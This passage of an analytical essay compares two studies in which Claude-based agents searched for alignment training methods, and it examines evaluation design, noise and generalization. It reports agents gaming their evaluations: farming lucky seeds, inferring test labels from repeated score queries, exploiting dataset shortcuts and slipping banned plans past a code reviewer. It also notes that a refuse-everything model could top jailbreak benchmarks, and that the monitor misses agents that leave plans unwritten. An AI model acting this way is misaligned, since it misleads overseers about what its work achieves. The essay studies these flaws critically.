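where "accuracy with correct labels" is what the student reaches if it trains on the right answers. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen the right answers scores 1. Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time and a student with correct labels reaches 80%. A PGR of 0.23 is then an accuracy of 68.5%, and a PGR of 0.97 is 79.6%. The division also magnifies noise. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of 1.3 accuracy points becomes 0.08 of PGR.

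Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on labels the teacher was confident about. The best of these methods scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. They shared findings and code, and each started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Their best method scored 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

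### A test set that became a validation set

The agents had no labels for the test examples, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. The scores covered examples from the same sources as the training data and examples from two other collections of preferences. The researchers call the data held-out, but acknowledge that unlimited submissions made it essentially a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore a validation score, and the score drop on fresh chat examples is unknown.

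Some agents used this access to try many random seeds and keep the luckiest, and in an extreme case an agent used the lucky model to train the next generation. Some worked out individual test labels from the scores they got back. Wen and colleagues predicted none of these exploits, and after they patched the environment the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits the agents budgeted their submissions and still used the same exploits. Wen and colleagues didn't try Bertran and colleagues' method of returning only a yes or no for each submission.

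On the math and coding tasks, where a model judges whether a solution is correct, the agents also found shortcuts that needed no teacher, such as picking the most common answer to a math problem, which was usually right. Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But methods that exploited dataset patterns also did well on the harder math and coding problems meant to test generalization, because the patterns held there too. Because of these shortcuts, the researchers let the agents optimize only on the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and kept math and coding for later tests.

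Luck is unlikely to explain most of the 0.74 gap between the agents' score of 0.97 and the human baseline of 0.23. In the invented example above, the best of 1,000 equally good submissions would score about 0.27 too high if their errors were uncorrelated, and about 0.09 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. Both figures are well below 0.74. Five other methods that the researchers describe, built on quite different ideas, scored between 0.62 and 0.93. Lucky seeds could easily decide which of the top few methods came first, but they are unlikely to have lifted all of these methods so far above the baseline.

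The researchers also tracked the methods' complexity, measured by code length and a language model's rating. Complexity rose with PGR early on, then stayed nearly flat while PGR kept rising. An agent that was adding tricks to fit one dataset would more likely have produced ever longer recipes. Flat complexity doesn't rule out seed selection, though, because choosing a favorable seed doesn't make a recipe more complex.

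### New datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the ideas also worked on the math and coding tasks. They allowed themselves to retune settings but not to change the methods, and any retuning against the new scores would have raised those scores a little. The method that did best on chat reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The coding result is half the chat score but still double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method reached 0.75 on math and made performance worse on coding.

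The researchers attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's own predictions before training, which are much less accurate for code than for math. More chat examples in the test set would not have revealed this weakness, because the method worked on chat.

A later trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, had the same problem. The researchers adapted one of the agents' methods to the model, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method compares the teacher's label for each example with the untrained student's prediction, estimates how likely the label is to be wrong, and trains the student on corrected labels. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's predictions were too weak to correct many labels, at least when the researchers asked for a one-letter answer. They suspect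 that a better way of getting its predictions would help, but they didn't try one.

According to the research post, the method tested in the production trial had scored 0.78 on chat, not the winning method's 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless describes the tested method as the agents' "most effective", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's gains vanished in production. The study does not show how the winning method would have performed on a production model.

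### Ten alignment failures with several benchmarks each

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed much of this design. They picked ten kinds of bad behavior and had agents look for training methods that reduce them. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior until progress stopped or 48 hours had passed. The agents trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

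In each round, an agent reads a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, proposes a training method and writes it up. A monitoring model checks the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submits the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents see the benchmarks' names and their model's scores, but never the test examples.

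Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents optimize. For every benchmark b, the evaluator computes the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training has closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The agents maximize the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 34%. If it does no better than the untrained model on any one of them, the result is zero, so an agent can't win by solving one benchmark and ignoring the others. Sycophancy shows how strict this is. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

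The optimized scores for the winning methods were:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed (%) | What the unseen benchmark changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 44 | 96 | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 163 | 82 | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 151 | 79 | An agent that uses tools |
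| Jailbreaks | Gives in to disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67 | New disguises and a new grader |
| Social bias | Lets demographics shape what it writes | 170 | 60 | Two-person stories, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 209 | 57 | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | Grabs advantages by harmful means | 162 | 41 | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 200 | 40 | Checking summaries |
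| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 188 | 39 | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Caves to the user's opinion | 221 | 26 | New dataset, repeated pushback |

The teams tended to try the most methods on the failures where they made the least progress, so across failures, more attempts don't predict a higher score. Scores on the easy failures probably reached their ceiling early, which ended those runs.

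The evaluator also rejects any method that clearly harms the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions. The score for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten still passed, because the check catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Agents are not penalized for smaller drops.

### The unseen benchmark and the audits

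For each failure, the researchers held out one benchmark that the agents never optimized, which had to test the same underlying weakness with different material. The method with the highest optimized score beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, which would happen about once in 1,000 tries if the methods had no effect there. Chen, Wen and Kirchner plot the scores on the unseen benchmarks as bars without printing the numbers, so they give no exact drop for any failure.

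They then ran audits with Petri, an automated tool in which one language model writes a scenario and tries to provoke the bad behavior in the target model over one, three or five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled this role and also rated the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

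The researchers audited whichever of the top three leaderboard methods did best on the unseen benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the unseen benchmark a validation set for that choice, which leaves the audit as the real test. The choice should inflate the unseen scores only mildly. The benchmarks average about 200 examples, and at that size the best of three methods that all have a true accuracy of 80% would score about 2.4 points too high. The ten-out-of-ten result doesn't have this problem, because it uses the top method on the leaderboard.

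For two failures, the researchers audited methods from several points on the leaderboard, with 100 audits each (lower is safer):

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the optimized scores, with little or no further gain above that. A low correlation among the leading candidates would produce this pattern, but four methods per failure are too few to tell whether that is the cause. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest other explanations, including that the small target models had already become about as safe as they could without losing ability.

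The audit scores in the same table can be compared with the optimized benchmark scores. The deception winner closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but in the audit it covered only 28% of the distance from 7.5 to the best possible score of 1. For prompt injection, the figures were 79% and 86%. The scales differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the benchmark score was a much better guide to the audit result for prompt injection than for deception.

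### The best of about 150

The researchers caution that each winning score is inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. The size of the inflation depends on the benchmark. Suppose the untrained model scores 50% on each of three benchmarks with 200 examples, and 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, so each closes 60% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The standard error on one benchmark is 2.8 accuracy points, or 5.7 points of gap closed. Averaging the three benchmarks reduces it to about 3.3 points of gap closed. The best of the 150 methods would then appear to close about 69% of the gap if the methods' errors were uncorrelated, and about 63% if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

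Luck of this size can't produce a score of 82%, but it can determine the order of the leading methods. Scores also vary between whole runs. On sycophancy, variants of the set-up with one part removed or replaced had final scores between 17% and 29%, and the researchers say that repeating the same set-up can change the score by more than the gaps between the variants. On deception, the agents' main run reached 82%, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs.

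The caution matters most for the comparison with people. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the researchers scored each idea with three random seeds, while the agents' figure is the maximum over a long search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

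Agents in this study also farmed seeds, meaning they reran the same method in the hope of a better score. A monitor that read the agents' records flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and 26 of those were such reruns. Ten copied the format of a benchmark in their training data, and in eight the agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no flagged method became a reported winner. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that did not write down its plans.

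### Optimizing a single benchmark

The researchers expected that the methods generalized because they had been optimized on a variety of benchmarks. To test this, they had a team working on prompt injection optimize only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks that the main run had optimized, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model worse on one and hardly changing it on the other.

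However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark that served as the unseen test in the main study. If the researchers had tested only on InjecAgent, optimizing a single benchmark would have looked like a success. One unseen benchmark is therefore a weak test of generalization, including for the ten successes in the main study.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team optimized a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then scored each team's winner on three measures it hadn't optimized: the other two benchmarks and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. For every team, one measure rose and two fell relative to the untrained model, so each winner got worse on at least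 one of the other jailbreak benchmarks. The average change across the three measures was within 0.03 of zero for each team.

A model can also score well on a single safety benchmark by refusing everything. The evaluator in this experiment rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. One of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the agents would have submitted models like this, and their scores on other jailbreak benchmarks might well have risen too, since a model that refuses everything is hard to jailbreak.

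Neither experiment fully compares the two designs. The main prompt-injection run had optimized on the benchmarks where the single-benchmark method failed, so it would naturally do better there. A fair comparison would score the winning method from each design on several benchmarks that neither design had optimized on.

### Larger models and a production checkpoint

A method that works on a small model may fail on a bigger one, as the April production trial suggested. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the methods that had done best on the unseen benchmark to retrain models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. The gains on that benchmark persisted, and in the audits the larger models were as safe as their untrained versions or safer. The largest had only 14 billion parameters.

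In another experiment, the agents optimized much larger models directly. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The score came from 548 Petri conversations covering ten kinds of harm, including deception, misinformation and help with self-harm. It was the share of the ten areas that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the gaps closed in those areas. The best accepted submissions scored 21.6% and 38.7%. The main study had used the Petri audit as its independent test, but here the audit was the validation score, and the researchers report no safety result for these winners from any other test.

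The highest-scoring submission for the 32B model reached 48.0%, but the evaluator rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Every submission that scored between 21.6% and 48.0% failed the same check. The winner barely passed, with a refusal score of 1.047 against 1.011 for the untrained model, on a scale from 1 to 10. It passed because the lower end of its confidence interval just touched the limit of 1.024. A search that keeps the highest-scoring submission that passes a check will tend to end right at the check's limit, and it will favor submissions that were lucky on the check as well as on the score.

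The researchers also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could only write training data, not invent training methods. In about 60 hours they tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

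This result is more encouraging than the April trial, but it doesn't show that methods transfer from small models to production models. In April, the researchers took a method that agents had found on a small model and tried it on a production model. Here the agents searched on the production-grade model itself, so the result shows only that the search works at that scale. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 scores on the audit that the agents were optimizing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that they measured only ten failures and didn't check whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

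### Differences between the two designs

The August methods seem to have transferred better, but the two studies differ in many ways:

| | April: weak-to-strong | August: ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents submitted | Predictions for the test examples | A trained model |
| Test examples they could see | All, without labels | None |
| Scored submissions | Unlimited | One model per round, 44 to 221 methods per failure |
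| What they optimized | PGR on one task | Geometric mean of three to five benchmarks |
| Later tests | Two new tasks, one production model | Unseen benchmark, audits, larger models |
| Did a later test help choose a method? | Not reported, though the researchers retuned settings on the new tasks | Yes, the unseen benchmark chose the method for the audits and larger models |
| Standard for success | Human-tuned methods and training on correct labels | The untrained model |

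Only the number of benchmarks has been tested in its own experiment, and even that evidence is not clear-cut because of the InjecAgent result. The April researchers had independently given the same advice, recommending that agents optimize on several datasets and that people then test the ideas on entirely new ones.

Submitting a trained model instead of predictions should also matter, because an agent that never handles the test examples can't recover their labels or tailor its predictions to them. It can still rerun a method to try to get a lucky score, as in 26 of the flagged agents' methods. The code review before training may have blocked other exploits. Nobody has run the August design without these protections or the April design with them, so their separate effects are unknown. The agents also used different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8.

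Part of the apparent improvement comes from easier tests. On the unseen benchmarks, the August researchers gave new questions to a model that the agents had already trained, and for power seeking and privacy violation, those questions came from another part of a benchmark that the agents had optimized. In the April study, a method had to work again from scratch on a new task, with a new set of teacher's mistakes. Among the August tests, only those on larger models required a method to work a second time, and it had to fix the same failure as before.

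The August standard for success was also lower. A method counted as transferring if it beat a model with no safety training from the agents. The best April method would pass a similar test on both new tasks, since it recovered much of the gap on math and about half on coding.

Neither team held back examples from the same sources as the optimized ones to score once at the end. With such a set, they could have measured how much of the score drop came from the change of task and how much from luck or overfitting to the test set that the agents kept querying. If the April winner had scored about 0.97 on new chat examples, the fall to 0.47 on coding would come entirely from the change of task. If it had scored 0.85, some of its lead would have been luck or overfitting. The same check would take little time in the August study, where the evaluator already runs automatically and each benchmark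 takes at most about 30 minutes.
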